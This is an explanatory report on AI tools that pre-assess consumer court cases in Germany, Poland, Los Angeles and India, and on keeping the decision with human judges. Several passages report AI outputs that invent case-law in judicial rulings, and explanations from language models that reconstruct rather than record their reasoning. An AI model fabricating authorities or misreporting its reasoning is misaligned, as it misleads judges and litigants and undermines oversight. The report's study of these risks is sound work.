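# AI tools that pre-assess consumer cases for judges, and the limits set by human oversight

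## What pre-assessment of a consumer case means, and why courts want it

Pre-assessment is any evaluation of an individual case file by software before the judge has formed a view of it. A consumer case is a dispute between a private buyer, borrower or passenger and a business, whichever side sues. Some courts want pre-assessment because they receive thousands of consumer cases, most of them much alike, and have too few people to read them closely. German and Polish projects have targeted these cases, and researchers have built similar systems for debt collection in Los Angeles and for India's consumer commissions, the tribunals that hear complaints against sellers and service providers. The tools vary in how much of the judge's work they take over, from sorting files to proposing who should win.

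### A delayed flight, from filing to judgment

Suppose a passenger's flight from Frankfurt lands four hours late and the airline refuses to pay compensation. In certain cases, EU law gives travellers 250, 400 or 600 euros, depending on the distance, for a cancellation or a delay of more than three hours, according to the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk in *53.000 Klagen von Passagieren gegen Fluglinien im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

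Many passengers now hand their claim to a commercial portal, which pursues the airline for a share of the money, but this passenger sues alone. Germany has an official online service for such lawsuits. *Neues Onlineportal für Klagen von Fluggästen* (2025), a news report on its launch, describes how the passenger answers standard questions, learns whether a claim might exist, and then prepares the lawsuit digitally. Seven courts near the larger airports, including Frankfurt's, accept it in that form. None of this counts as pre-assessment, because the software has only helped the passenger and no court has a file yet.

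The claim then reaches the local court, the lowest German civil court. Staff open a file and send the claim to the airline, whose lawyers might answer that a thunderstorm closed the runway. The judge reads both sides, works out what they disagree about, takes evidence where it matters, and writes a judgment that sets out the result, the facts and the reasons. Even the evidence may be in writing, as the passenger's testimony was in AG Erding's *Endurteil v. 14.10.2025* (2025), a judgment from the local court that covers Munich's airport.

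A tool can enter anywhere between the opening of the file and the judge's first look at it. It can do five things there:

1. Sort the case: an air passenger suit, against this airline, over this flight, so it goes with the forty others about the same flight.
2. Extract facts, such as the scheduled and actual arrival times, the distance, the sum at stake and the airline's excuse.
3. Check requirements. A requirement check is a yes-or-no finding on whether the file satisfies one legal condition, for instance that the delay exceeded three hours.
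4. Recommend a result. A recommendation is the tool's proposed answer, on one requirement or on the whole case, which a person may reject. Here it might be "award 400 euros".
5. Draft text, from a procedural letter up to a full judgment.

### How close each step comes to the decision

Each of these steps brings the tool nearer to the decision, because the judge has less to work out alone and more to undo if the tool is wrong. After sorting, the judge still has to read the file. After extraction, the judge can start with the legal question, but already has the tool's numbers in mind. A requirement check applies a legal rule to those numbers, and a recommendation combines the checks into a suggested outcome. Once there is a draft, the judge is editing reasons that already support one outcome.

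The ladder is only a rule of thumb, though, because in a delay case the arrival time nearly decides the result. A passenger who arrives two hours and fifty-five minutes late gets nothing, but if the delay is ten minutes longer, the airline may owe 600 euros. "Arrival" could mean the moment the wheels touch the ground or the moment the doors open. Choosing between them is a legal question, and a tool that only extracts a time settles it without flagging the choice.

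Sorting complaints can also affect which precedents a tool finds. *Nyay-Darpan*, the Indian research system (Bhattacharyya, Kashid and colleagues, 2025), assigns each complaint to a sector such as insurance or telecommunications, then searches for similar past judgments only within that sector. The models tested often confused banking with insurance. When a complaint is assigned to the wrong sector, the system retrieves the wrong precedents.

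The timing of a tool's output also matters. With Frankfurt's tool FraUKe, the judge chooses the type of case and the outcome before the tool proposes text, according to Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“* (2023). A draft produced after the judge's choice arguably intrudes less than a one-line recommendation made before it.

German judges are asking for software that does more than sort cases. In March 2026, Sven Rebehn, who heads the German judges' association, told reporters that there was no standard software that takes in a case within seconds, compares it with existing judgments, identifies the legal requirements of the claim and proposes a decision. MOPO's *Klagewelle in Hamburg gegen Fluglinien* carries his full statement. Six months later, in the news agency report *53.000 Klagen von Passagieren gegen Fluglinien im Halbjahr*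 (2026), Rebehn was still saying that no mature application existed.

### How the tools read a file, and who checks them

Most recent designs use a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to instructions. On its own, a language model may answer from the general patterns of its training and get the details of the particular file wrong. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system finds the relevant pages or past judgments and gives them to the model before it answers. In our flight case, that might be the page of the airline's reply with the landing time on it. But if the search misses a page, the model answers without it.

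The tool therefore needs human oversight, which means a person's real ability to understand, check, reject and stop what it does. A judge who has full legal power to reject a recommendation but no time to open the file behind it lacks that ability.

The opposing risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that it does the most damage when people accept a wrong answer on a task they would have got right by themselves. A tool that performs well on average can still make particular cases worse in this way. Courts look for a tool because they are short of time, and that pressure presumably makes the bias worse.

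### Why consumer cases are the usual candidates

A claim for 250 euros still needs a file, a reply and a judgment, so small claims take a lot of court time per euro in dispute. The facts also repeat. Every passenger on our late flight, for example, has the same departure, arrival and thunderstorm. Each business uses a standard contract for all its customers, so the answer to a question about one clause will often apply to many other cases. The proof is mostly in documents, so nobody has to judge whether a witness was lying about a landing time.

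Lawyers use the term "mass claims" for thousands of separate lawsuits that raise nearly the same facts and legal questions. Unlike in a class action, each suit has its own parties and must be resolved individually. Examples include air passenger suits and Germany's diesel suits, in which car owners sued manufacturers over illegal devices that interfered with exhaust cleaning. *Dieselskandal bei Mercedes* (2024), a news report from March 2024, gave the courts' count of about 13,000 individual consumer suits pending in Stuttgart against Mercedes alone.

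Such waves do pass. SAT.1 REGIONAL's *Massenverfahren bleiben Thema für Zivilsenate am OLG* (2026) reports that the appeal court in Schleswig had fewer than 100 diesel cases left by early 2025, and that its president said in May 2026 that this mass litigation was over for his court. Suits over stolen Facebook data and tracking by Facebook's parent company Meta had followed. A court that spends two years building a tool for one wave of cases could well finish it as those cases run out.

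Some files also look routine but are not. In the Erding case, the claimant was a company that had taken over the passenger's claim, and the parties argued about whether German rules on legal services applied to a company that worked entirely from abroad. A tool that looked only for the delay and the distance would have missed this dispute.

Consumer cases are delicate because one side often has no lawyer or does not turn up. Roughly three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person who cannot afford a lawyer, according to research cited by Worledge and colleagues. In debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond. The rest face a default judgment, in which the court rules for the claimant because the defendant did not respond. The claimants in the cases Worledge and colleagues studied are debt buyers, companies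 that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them.

A tool's mistakes are more worrying in the debt case than in the flight case. If it misreads the landing time, the airline's lawyers have every reason to object, and the passenger may have the backing of a claims portal. If it misreads the date of the last credit card payment and so misses that the debt is too old to sue on, the debtor isn't there to object, and the court's reviewer is the only check left. Repetition makes this worse, because a tool that misreads a company's standard form will make the same mistake in every suit that includes the form.

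### The caseloads

Indian law sets consumer commissions a target of three months for a complaint, or five if goods need testing, according to Mint's *Over 574,000 cases pending before consumer forums, govt tells Lok Sabha* (2026). But The Indian Express' *Nearly 6 lakh cases pending in consumer commissions, over 860 posts vacant* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000) cites data from 19 state-level commissions, where on average 35% of cases had been waiting for more than three years. India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, said in August 2026 that the delays had defeated the purpose of the commissions, as IANS reported in *CJI Surya Kant flags massive backlog in consumer forums* (2026). The news agency report *Klagen von Fluggästen belasten Gerichte zunehmend* (2026) gives 2025 figures that Germany's judges' association collected from courts near large airports.

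| Where | Caseload | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt local court | about 15,000 air passenger cases a year | November 2023 | Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg |
| Frankfurt local court | 19,374 new air passenger suits | 2025 | *Klagen von Fluggästen belasten Gerichte zunehmend* |
| Frankfurt local court | 8,314 new air passenger suits | first half of 2026 | *53.000 Klagen von Passagieren gegen Fluglinien im Halbjahr* |
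| Stuttgart | about 13,000 pending diesel suits against Mercedes | March 2024 | *Dieselskandal bei Mercedes* |
| Los Angeles | up to 30,000 debt-collection default requests a year | study of 2026 | Worledge and colleagues |
| India | over 545,000 pending consumer cases | September 2023 | Bhattacharyya and colleagues |
| India | 574,333 pending consumer cases | January 2026 | Mint |
| India | 593,109 pending consumer cases | July 2026 | The Indian Express |

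The number of air passenger suits in Frankfurt rose and then fell again. Doubling the figure for the first half of 2026 gives about 16,600 for the year, close to the old round number. All the local courts in the state of Hesse together received 76,891 new civil suits in 2025, excluding family matters (Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz, 2026), and Frankfurt's air passenger suits came to about a quarter of that. At Königs Wusterhausen, the small-town court that covers Berlin's airport, such suits made up 93% of civil cases.

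Court attorneys in Los Angeles have an average of four minutes per request to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements, and the files in the study's sample run to about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues calculated that average from weekly cases and weekly staff hours rather than by timing the work. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. The law students who checked a sample against written guidelines for the study needed 14.1 minutes per case, which would bring the total to about 7,000 hours. Errors get through at the court's pace. Of 188 cases in which it had granted default judgment, 4% had defects that should have ruled it out. Los Angeles therefore has as much reason to want a tool for accuracy as for speed.

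Part of the courts' caseload comes from automation on the claimants' side. The German judges' association regards the passenger portals as a main reason for the number of suits, and Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to file even faster. Courts that receive automated claims understandably want software to read them.

It is less clear whether reading is what delays the cases. *Überlastung des Amtsgerichts Köln* (Pfeil, 2024), a parliamentary question to the state government, cites about 37,300 air passenger cases in 2023 at the local court in Cologne, where Lufthansa has its legal seat. The count rose to about 41,300 in 2024 and fell to 22,491 in 2025. The judges' association credits the fall to Lufthansa's greater readiness to settle out of court, and the airline also reported better punctuality. One company's change in behavior may therefore have spared the court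 close to 19,000 suits in a year.

India's consumer commissions received 162,474 cases in 2025 and disposed of 150,197, so the backlog grew by about 12,000. In July 2026, more than a third of the posts for presidents and members at district level were vacant. Software that summarises case files can save serving members time, but it cannot fill the vacant posts. Ashim Sanyal of the advocacy group Consumer Voice told Mint that the real bottleneck was manpower.

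## Choosing the cases and the step the tool takes over

A court that wants a pre-assessment tool has to choose a type of case and decide how much of the work to hand over. In Germany and Poland, courts and ministries chose cases largely by volume, building tools for the suits that were piling up: diesel appeals, flight claims and Swiss-franc loans. They differed much more on how much work to hand over. Some tools sort files and others draft judgments, but the German ones in regular use mostly do simpler tasks, such as sorting.

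The evidence for that is a project list in *Grundlagenpapier 2026* (2026), by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte). The list dates from April 2026 and gives each tool's purpose, and usually its builder and stage of development.

### OLGA and the diesel appeals

Four panels of Stuttgart's higher regional court heard only diesel appeals and had more than 13,000 of them open, according to Metz's *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (2024). Metz is an engineer at IBM, which built the court's tool, OLGA. The judges had already divided the appeals into categories and written an order for each category, giving the parties the court's provisional view of the appeal. The slow step was finding the right category. For every appeal, somebody had to go through the pleadings, note the features that mattered, match them to a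 category and copy the details into the order.

OLGA takes over most of that search:

1. It goes through the appeal's documents in the court's electronic file.
2. It extracts the features that decide which category the appeal belongs to.
3. It proposes a category.
4. The judge sees the proposal in a table of cases, can open the passage behind each extracted feature, and can change the category.
5. The extracted details go into the order that the judges wrote for that category, and the court either sends the order or hears the case.

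Each OLGA category comes with a finished text, so a judge who accepts the category has also accepted most of the answer. In practice, the category works more like a recommendation than a sorting label. It helps that the judges had the orders ready before the software existed, and that they can check the passage on which a proposal rests. Metz also sees an advantage in letting judges handle cases in batches. A court should watch that feature closely, since few people look hard at files late in a large batch.

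Development was quick by the vendor's account. Metz reports that the prototype took five weeks and scaling it up to daily use took three months. The state's justice ministry set up the project in 2022, and judges from the diesel panels joined the team as experts, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2023), a parliamentary paper with the ministry's answers to questions from the liberal party.

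The judges estimated that OLGA considerably shortened the work of finding out what the parties disagreed about, and that without it the existing staff would need many years to clear the backlog. On that basis the ministry called the tool a success. Metz speaks of "massive" savings. Neither source gives figures for minutes per appeal with and without the tool, or for how often judges had to correct a category. The software could presumably count the corrections automatically.

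### FraUKe, KAI and MAKI: three answers to flight claims

Germany's justice ministers singled out flight claims in June 2021. In *Effizientere Bearbeitung von Fluggastrechteklagen bei Gericht durch den Einsatz von digitalen Systemen* (Justizministerkonferenz, 2021), they noted that the suits kept coming and that both passengers and airlines were already using specialised software. They asked the federal justice minister to look into digital support for judges in claims that can be handled in a standard way. Several tools followed, and each involves the judge at a different point.

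With FraUKe, the judge first picks a category, such as bad weather, and an outcome. According to the Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg, the software then takes details such as the flight data from the statement of claim and assembles a statement of facts and the reasons from text blocks that fit those choices. The judge can add more blocks, for instance on earlier rulings in similar disputes, edit all the blocks and export the judgment.

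Starting with the judge's choice caps the savings, because what FraUKe saves is mainly typing. The judge still has to read the file to know which outcome to pick. (Or the judge picks one after a glance and lets the fluent draft do the convincing, which would defeat the purpose.)

Hesse and Brandenburg agreed in November 2023 that both would use FraUKe, but at that point it was a demonstrator. The court presidents' list marks the project as completed rather than live. Hesse now plans to test MAKI.

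KAI belongs to the local court at Königs Wusterhausen. Law firms that specialise in flight claims send long pleadings made up of text blocks, so the same arguments recur across files. Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's *KI entlastet die Brandenburger Justiz* (2024), a December press release, describes KAI as a tool that would analyse the recurring questions, extract the legal arguments and set them side by side for the judge. It drew on thousands of judgments and orders from the local court and the appeal court above it, which the courts first had to anonymise. The project had cost about 140,000 euros by the time of the press release.

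The ministry also claimed that "first tests" had shown KAI's potential to make the courts' work significantly easier. It gave no figures, and in the same press release it said it expected a first working version only in the following quarter, so judges can hardly have used a finished tool to decide real cases in those tests.

Later descriptions give KAI a more modest role. *KI-Projekt MAKI*, published in June 2025 by the state's renamed ministry (Ministerium der Justiz und für Digitalisierung Brandenburg), describes it as a research tool already in use. The court presidents' entry describes a database of flight-claim decisions with a chatbot interface. If that's all KAI is now, it may not do pre-assessment. A judge could ask how the court has treated bird strikes and get old decisions back, but the tool would not evaluate the new file.

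MAKI is the broadest of the three. Lower Saxony's justice ministry devised it with federal money, and Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Brandenburg joined. The plan combines data extraction, a store of text blocks and generative AI. Judges write and adapt their own blocks, and the system should then recognise similar cases and offer the text the judge used before. The court presidents also list file summaries and comparisons of file contents among its functions. heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* adds support for legal analysis.

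A tool that learns from a judge's earlier texts is appealing because its suggestions will sound right to that judge. But it will also repeat the judge's old mistakes, and somebody has to review the text blocks whenever an appeal court changes its position.

In June 2025 the partners wanted to finish the text-block component by the summer and then start pilots at local courts near large airports. Ten months later MAKI was still in development. Two regional courts in Lower Saxony, Hildesheim and Osnabrück, were testing it, as was Hamburg. Baden-Württemberg planned to join a test on flight claims.

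The same list includes two less famous flight tools that differ widely in how much work they take over. At Erding, a pilot project extracts data from the statement of claim and drafts a judgment for selected types of case. It may be limited to these types because the claim usually contains little of the airline's defence. In Cologne, a tool in live operation uses plain text search, without AI, to recognise flight claims among incoming PDFs. It then copies the parties' names and addresses into the case management system so that staff don't have to type them.

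### Poland's assistant for Swiss-franc loans

Polish banks used to sell mortgages tied to the Swiss franc, and borrowers now ask the courts to declare the contracts void. If a court does so, bank and borrower have to settle what each has paid the other. Poland's justice ministry counted more than 200,000 pending franc cases in December 2024 (Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości, *Działania Ministerstwa Sprawiedliwości w związku ze sprawami frankowymi*, 2024). In its view, the EU's Court of Justice and the Polish courts had already settled the questions of substance, and much of the remaining work was therefore repetitive.

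The ministry's remedy is the Digital Judge's Assistant. Myrcha (2026), a secretary of state at the ministry, listed its four parts for a member of parliament in January 2026:

- software that reads scanned pleadings and enters their data in the court's case register
- a database with summaries of the EU court's case-law
- a calculator that works out what bank and borrower owe each other under a void contract
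- an algorithm that produces draft decisions.

The database and the calculator carry the least risk. People wrote the summaries in the database. By the end of 2024, a team of 16 was working through about 180 judgments and had more than 400 summaries ready, each with a link to the full text. The calculator does arithmetic that either party can redo, although a judge may still have to decide which payments count.

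It is less clear what the tool will draft. In December 2024 the ministry wanted it to help judges write the reasons for their judgments. In May 2025, Myrcha (2025) described a tool that would generate draft reasons from scanned documents. By January 2026 the aim was draft decisions. Reasons can follow a result that the judge has already reached, as in Frankfurt, whereas a draft decision proposes the result. The change may just be loose wording, since Myrcha's January answer also mentions draft decisions made from templates with automatically filled fields. That sounds closer to FraUKe than to a program that picks the winner. A court that joins the pilot should ask whether the tool will fill in templates or propose the result.

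Under the timetable in Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości's *Cyfrowy Sąd* (2025), a March 2025 presentation, the database, the calculator and automatic registration of lawsuits were due in the pilot courts by the third quarter of 2025. The document generator was due in early 2026 and full production in the third quarter of 2026. In March 2025 the project had a working prototype for registering lawsuits but no budget.

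Myrcha wrote in May 2025 that several courts were piloting the assistant. In December, however, the minister issued *Zarządzenie w sprawie powierzenia zadań związanych z realizacją projektu „Cyfrowy Sąd”* (Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości, 2025), which still assigned appeal court directors to support building and testing models that sort and extract court documents. That order concerns the wider digital court programme, for which the assistant is a testing ground. It's unclear whether any judge had a working draft generator by autumn 2026.

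### What the savings claims rest on

| Tool | Builder | Cost given | Evidence on time saved | Latest status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLGA | IBM | none | judges' estimates | live in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, April 2026 | Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte; Landtag von Baden-Württemberg |
| FraUKe | IBM | none | none | demonstrator completed, April 2026 | Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte |
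| KAI | One Thousand | about 140,000 euros by December 2024 | "first tests" without figures | in use for research, June 2025 | Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg; Ministerium der Justiz und für Digitalisierung Brandenburg |
| MAKI | SINC, University of Göttingen | none | none | testing, April 2026 | Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte |
| Polish assistant | not named | none | none | four parts still described as aims, January 2026 | Myrcha |

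There seems to be no independent measurement of any of these tools. The best evidence is the Stuttgart judges' estimate, which deserves some weight because they know the work and had thousands of appeals to compare. But some of them helped to build the tool. Their estimate also doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the standard orders, which would have saved time without it.

In Poland, a simple before-and-after comparison could easily mislead. Courts of first instance finished 66 franc cases for every 100 that arrived in 2023, and almost 95 in the first three quarters of 2024, before the AI assistant existed. Banks and borrowers also reached 35,509 settlements between January and October 2024. The explanatory memorandum to a bill on franc cases, published by the Sejm (the lower house of Poland's parliament), mentions 50 additional assistant posts for courts in pilot projects.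 If the courts that test the software also get more staff, their output will rise even if the software doesn't help.

Satisfied users don't prove much either. Two judges in Hechingen gave Codefy, a program that structures case files, only top and second-best marks in a 2022 questionnaire. Bavaria has introduced it statewide, but Hesse finished its own pilot and has no current plans to use it. Hesse also looked into automating repetitive office steps in a project called Emma, found only marginal gains and decided against a wider rollout. Negative results like this are useful, and more projects should be set up so that they can produce them.

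### One flight-delay claim, fact by fact

If the passenger from Frankfurt flew to Athens, about 1,800 kilometres away, and arrived four hours late, the claim is for 400 euros.

Such claims still rest on EU Regulation 261/2004. An ordinance by Ministerium der Justiz und für Digitalisierung Brandenburg (2026) opens the online procedure at Königs Wusterhausen to claims under the regulation from 1 October 2026. The German government was still negotiating a revision with its EU partners in mid-June, according to a legal-tech association's entry in Lobbyregister's *Revision der Fluggastrechte-Verordnung (EG) Nr. 261/2004* (2026). The present threshold and amounts apply until a revision takes effect.

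A developer who worked only from the regulation's text would miss some of the law, which comes from court rulings. The EU's Court of Justice extended compensation from cancellations to long delays in 2009, and ruled in 2014 that a flight has arrived when a door opens. The text does include the airline's main defence, that it owes no compensation if extraordinary circumstances caused the delay and all reasonable measures would not have prevented it.

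| Question | Where the answer usually is | What a tool can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which flight, on which day? | booking confirmation | extract it |
| Is the claimant the passenger or a company that took over the claim? | statement of claim | extract it and flag companies |
| How far is it from Frankfurt to Athens? | airport coordinates | calculate it |
| When was the flight due, and when did a door open? | booking, airline's reply | extract both times and flag any dispute |
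| Has the airline already paid something? | both sides' pleadings | extract it and flag any dispute |
| What caused the delay? | airline's reply, weather and flight records | show what each side claims |
| Was the cause extraordinary? | depends on the law and the evidence | find similar judgments |
| Could reasonable measures have prevented the delay? | depends on the law and the evidence | find similar judgments |

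Suppose a thunderstorm closed the runway until three o'clock and a flight to Athens was due to leave at five. The flight left late because the storm had delayed its aircraft's return from an earlier trip. The airline blames the weather. The passenger replies that the storm ended two hours before the scheduled departure and that an airline of this size should have had another aircraft available.

Nobody disputes the times, and a tool could extract them all correctly. But a judge still has to decide whether a storm that hit an earlier flight also excuses this one, and how much spare capacity one can reasonably expect of an airline. With FraUKe, the judge would make those decisions by choosing the category and the outcome. A tool that sorted the file into "weather" and offered the standard dismissal would make them itself, though everyone involved might see this as mere sorting.

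Grouping the forty suits over this flight makes sense, but copying facts from one suit into the next is risky because German civil judges decide each case on what its parties put forward. If one passenger's lawyer disputes the storm and another doesn't, their suits can properly end differently.

The amount of information a tool needs to extract may also shrink. In the online procedure, the passenger types the flight number and times into a form, so the court already receives them as data. The court presidents similarly say of court software in general that structured data exchange or fixed rules often suit the courts better than machine learning. That leaves a more ambitious tool with the tasks in the last two rows of the table, where it's hardest to tell whether the answer is right.

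### Criteria for a case type, and signs of a bad one

Kaucz (2025), in *Wspomaganie sędziów przez sztuczną inteligencję*, a comparative report from Poland's Institute of Justice, found a preference for easy cases elsewhere too. China uses AI mainly for routine and mass cases, and Estonia for administrative and low-value ones. Kaucz also lists conditions for handing a task to AI: it must be computable, fit an algorithm, and be sustainable, applicable and supported by available data. Those are sensible but abstract. A court that has to choose could work through more concrete questions:

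1. Will the cases outlast the development? Count the new filings each month, and ask whether one company's decision to settle or one supreme court ruling could end them. OLGA's three months leave more room for error than the Polish assistant's planned two years.
2. Have the judges already written the categories and standard texts? Stuttgart's had. If the judges of a court can't agree on the categories, a tool will only hide the disagreement.
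3. Do most of the legal requirements depend on facts in the documents, and can a second person check each one in a minute or so? Arrival times pass this test, and reasonable measures don't.
4. Are the files and past judgments available in usable form? OLGA could draw on electronic files, KAI needed thousands of anonymised decisions first, and the Polish courts have to scan their pleadings.
5. Is the law stable, and does somebody have the job of updating the tool? One proposal for the flight regulation would have started compensation only after five hours on flights of up to 3,500 kilometres. Our passenger to Athens would get nothing under it. For a while the court would also need both rules at once, one for old flights and one for new.
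6. Do both sides usually take part? Where they don't, as in the Los Angeles debt cases, the court has to make up for the missing objections with more checking of its own.
7. Would something simpler do? A form, a text search or a calculator may remove most of the work, and so may another court's tool.

Whether states should develop these tools separately is disputed. Software from Germany's federal digitalisation programme is in principle free for all the states, apart from the cost of adapting, running and maintaining it. Baden-Württemberg's ministry nevertheless defends separate development, because a state that acts alone can move faster and the ideas compete. The court presidents want to avoid isolated and parallel projects. FraUKe, KAI, MAKI and the Erding pilot all address the same regulation, but there are no published figures for comparing them. The presidents therefore seem to have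 the stronger argument, since competition only helps if someone can tell which tool works better.

A court should also measure how long the work takes now before it asks for offers. Suppose an hour of a judge's time costs 80 euros and a tool saves ten minutes per case. A project that costs 140,000 euros, like KAI's early phase, would then need 10,500 cases to pay for itself, not counting maintenance and the time judges spend on checking. Timing the work also helps the court choose which step the tool should take over. If most of the time goes into typing names, as it did in Cologne, a tool that drafts judgments solves the wrong problem. A tool that sorts cases is enough if the time goes into finding the right standard order.

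Some warning signs appear early. One is that the tool's aim grows from one announcement to the next, as with the Polish drafts. Nobody can test a tool whose task keeps changing. Another is a promise of savings before a working version exists. A court should also hesitate if its exceptional cases look just like its ordinary ones, as the company's claim at Erding did.

Cases in which one side never answers need particular care. They look ideal for a pilot because the files are uniform and no defence complicates the facts, but the pilot will run smoothly even if the tool is wrong.

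## Fixing what must stay with the judge

A court can delegate much of the work on a consumer case to a tool, but not the decision. Constitutions and human rights law set that limit independently of the EU AI Act, which adds its own duties. It is hard to say where deciding begins. A judge who signs a tool's draft without reading it has formally decided the case, although the tool's output determined the outcome. Letting software copy an address from the claim delegates none of the decision. Most of the German and Polish tools fall between these extremes.

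### Why a person has to decide

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives both sides of a civil dispute the right to a fair and public hearing "within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides a similar guarantee for rights under EU law. Neither text specifies that judges must be human, presumably because the drafters never imagined an alternative.

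Case-law fills part of the gap. In a 2020 case about how Iceland had appointed its appeal judges, the European Court of Human Rights described a tribunal as a body of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity. Software might one day have the competence, but it's hard to see what moral integrity would mean for software. However, the Court was considering political appointments when it gave this description, not whether software could judge cases.

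National constitutions are clearer. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", which the court presidents take to mean natural persons. The full version of their *KI Grundlagenpapier 2026* (April 2026) cites ordinary statutes in support. For example, a German judge must have social competence and swears to judge to the best of their knowledge and conscience. The Basic Law also guarantees everyone their lawful judge, assigned in advance by rules, and a ruling by a machine would breach that guarantee too. The presidents had already concluded in *Beschluss der 74. Jahrestagung zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2022) that the Basic Law forbids a "decision robot". The Warsaw legal scholar Szanciło (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Case Categories in Civil Proceedings* that Poland's constitution likewise reserves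 the administration of justice to humans.

In July 2026, the South African appeal judge Ingrid Opperman wrote that a lower judge's ruling would have violated the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court if "the true decision-maker was a machine". The case, *FJL v TGO*, was a dispute between parents over their children's school. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, reports that the lower judge's ruling contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, misquotations and a case that didn't exist. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case. She made no finding that the judge had used AI, and the outcome of the appeal didn't depend on it, so her remarks carry less weight than a ruling on the point would.

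Milo connects them with an earlier decision of South Africa's Constitutional Court, under which a court must do much more than sign. It must apply its own reasoning to the material issues and reach a conclusion on them. The German paper similarly argues that people can't take responsibility for a decision if they no longer have an adequate overview of its basis.

The duty covers facts as well as law. In their June 2026 resolution *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (Justizministerkonferenz), Germany's state justice ministers accepted that AI may structure a file and set the two sides' arguments side by side, especially in mass claims, but reserved the decision, including the binding finding of facts, to judges. They also asked the federal minister to consider rules on this in the coming reform of civil procedure. A judge who adopts an extracted arrival time without checking it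 has therefore delegated part of the decision, even if the extraction seemed clerical.

### What a law clerk may do

Judges have long let clerks draft for them, and an AI tool that drafts can look like a faster clerk. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal dealt with a dispute over a human assistant's drafting after an arbitration in 1999. The arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, told his assistant his view of the dispute and how he wanted the award written. The assistant wrote a first draft, which Reynolds restructured and changed in substance. The losing company learned from his detailed bill who had written the draft and asked the courts to review the award, arguing that he had delegated his decision to a clerk.

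The company lost. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, and in the court's view this could include a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The assistant must never take over the decision, however, and the test is "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". (Milo was that assistant, so he is hardly a neutral reporter, though he quotes the ruling directly.)

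This helps tools that draft after the judge has decided more than tools that recommend a result first. Reynolds had formed his view before anyone drafted anything. FraUKe, as Brandenburg's ministry described it, works in the same order, with the judge choosing the outcome before the software assembles the text. A tool that recommends a result first is more like a clerk who gives an arbitrator a finished award before the arbitrator has opened the file.

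The comparison fails in other ways too. The parties to the arbitration had agreed to the assistant, but a passenger who sues in Frankfurt doesn't choose the judge's software, and a debtor who never responds hasn't agreed to anything. A judge can also ask a clerk why the draft calls the storm extraordinary and expect the actual reason. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) warn that such explanations are plausible reconstructions, not records of what the model did.

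A clerk's mistakes also mislead only one judge, but a shared tool repeats its mistakes in every court that uses it. A clerk who invented a precedent would know it was invented. Quebec's Superior Court reportedly set aside an arbitrator's award in 2026 because invented authorities showed that he had in effect left the decision to an AI tool.

The tool has some advantages over a clerk. A court can run it on a thousand old files and count the errors, a test no clerk would accept, and can require it to link every statement to a page. These are good reasons to use a tool that drafts after the judge has decided, but a recommendation made before the judge decides is still not the kind of help the South African court approved.

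### The contract term that nobody mentions

A tool that works from the parties' arguments can miss whatever neither party argued. This is a serious fault in consumer cases because EU law requires judges to examine certain consumer protections even if no party raises them, a duty called own-motion review. One such protection is in Directive 93/13, under which an unfair term in a consumer contract doesn't bind the consumer. A term that the parties didn't negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights to the consumer's detriment.

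The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Pannon* ruling of 4 June 2009. Pannon, a Hungarian mobile phone company, brought a case against a customer in the court near its head office, as its standard contract allowed. She lived about 275 kilometres away and received a disability allowance. The Court held that a national judge must examine whether a term is unfair as soon as the judge has the legal and factual elements needed to do so. The judge must then not apply an unfair term, unless the consumer has been informed and objects to setting it aside.

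Later rulings extended the duty to situations that closely resemble the Los Angeles debt cases. In *Kancelaria Medius* (2020), a Polish company sued over a consumer loan it had taken over, and the borrower didn't take part. The Court of Justice held that a judge who doubts that the terms are fair must be able to investigate them, even when giving a default judgment. In *OPR-Finance* (2020), it required judges to check on their own motion whether a lender had assessed the borrower's ability to repay.

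Now suppose a debt buyer sues in an EU court on a consumer loan and the borrower stays silent. The tool runs five requirement checks on a 55-page file:

1. The borrower signed the contract.
2. The claimant owns the debt.
3. The sum adds up.
4. The debt isn't too old.
5. The borrower received the claim.

The answer to all five checks is "yes". But the standard terms on page 31 set penalty interest at 40% a year, and the claim includes that interest. The third check passes because the amounts are added up correctly. A judge who sees only the five answers has no reason to look at page 31.

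The Court of Justice doesn't seem to have ruled on a case like this. But the contract is in the file, so the court has what it needs to examine the term, and nothing in *Pannon* suggests that a judge is excused because the software left out a page. The judge probably won't notice the omission either. *Generatieve AI als onderzoekstool binnen de rechtspraak(?)* (van den Hurk and Klaar, 2026), a presentation by a Dutch appeal judge and a legal adviser, describes this problem for criminal files of more than 1,000 pages. The model picks fragments, builds a coherent account from them, and doesn't show the judge which parts of the file it ignored. Van den Hurk and Klaar add that a narrower question produces a narrower selection of facts. Five narrow questions about a loan will also narrow the facts the model selects.

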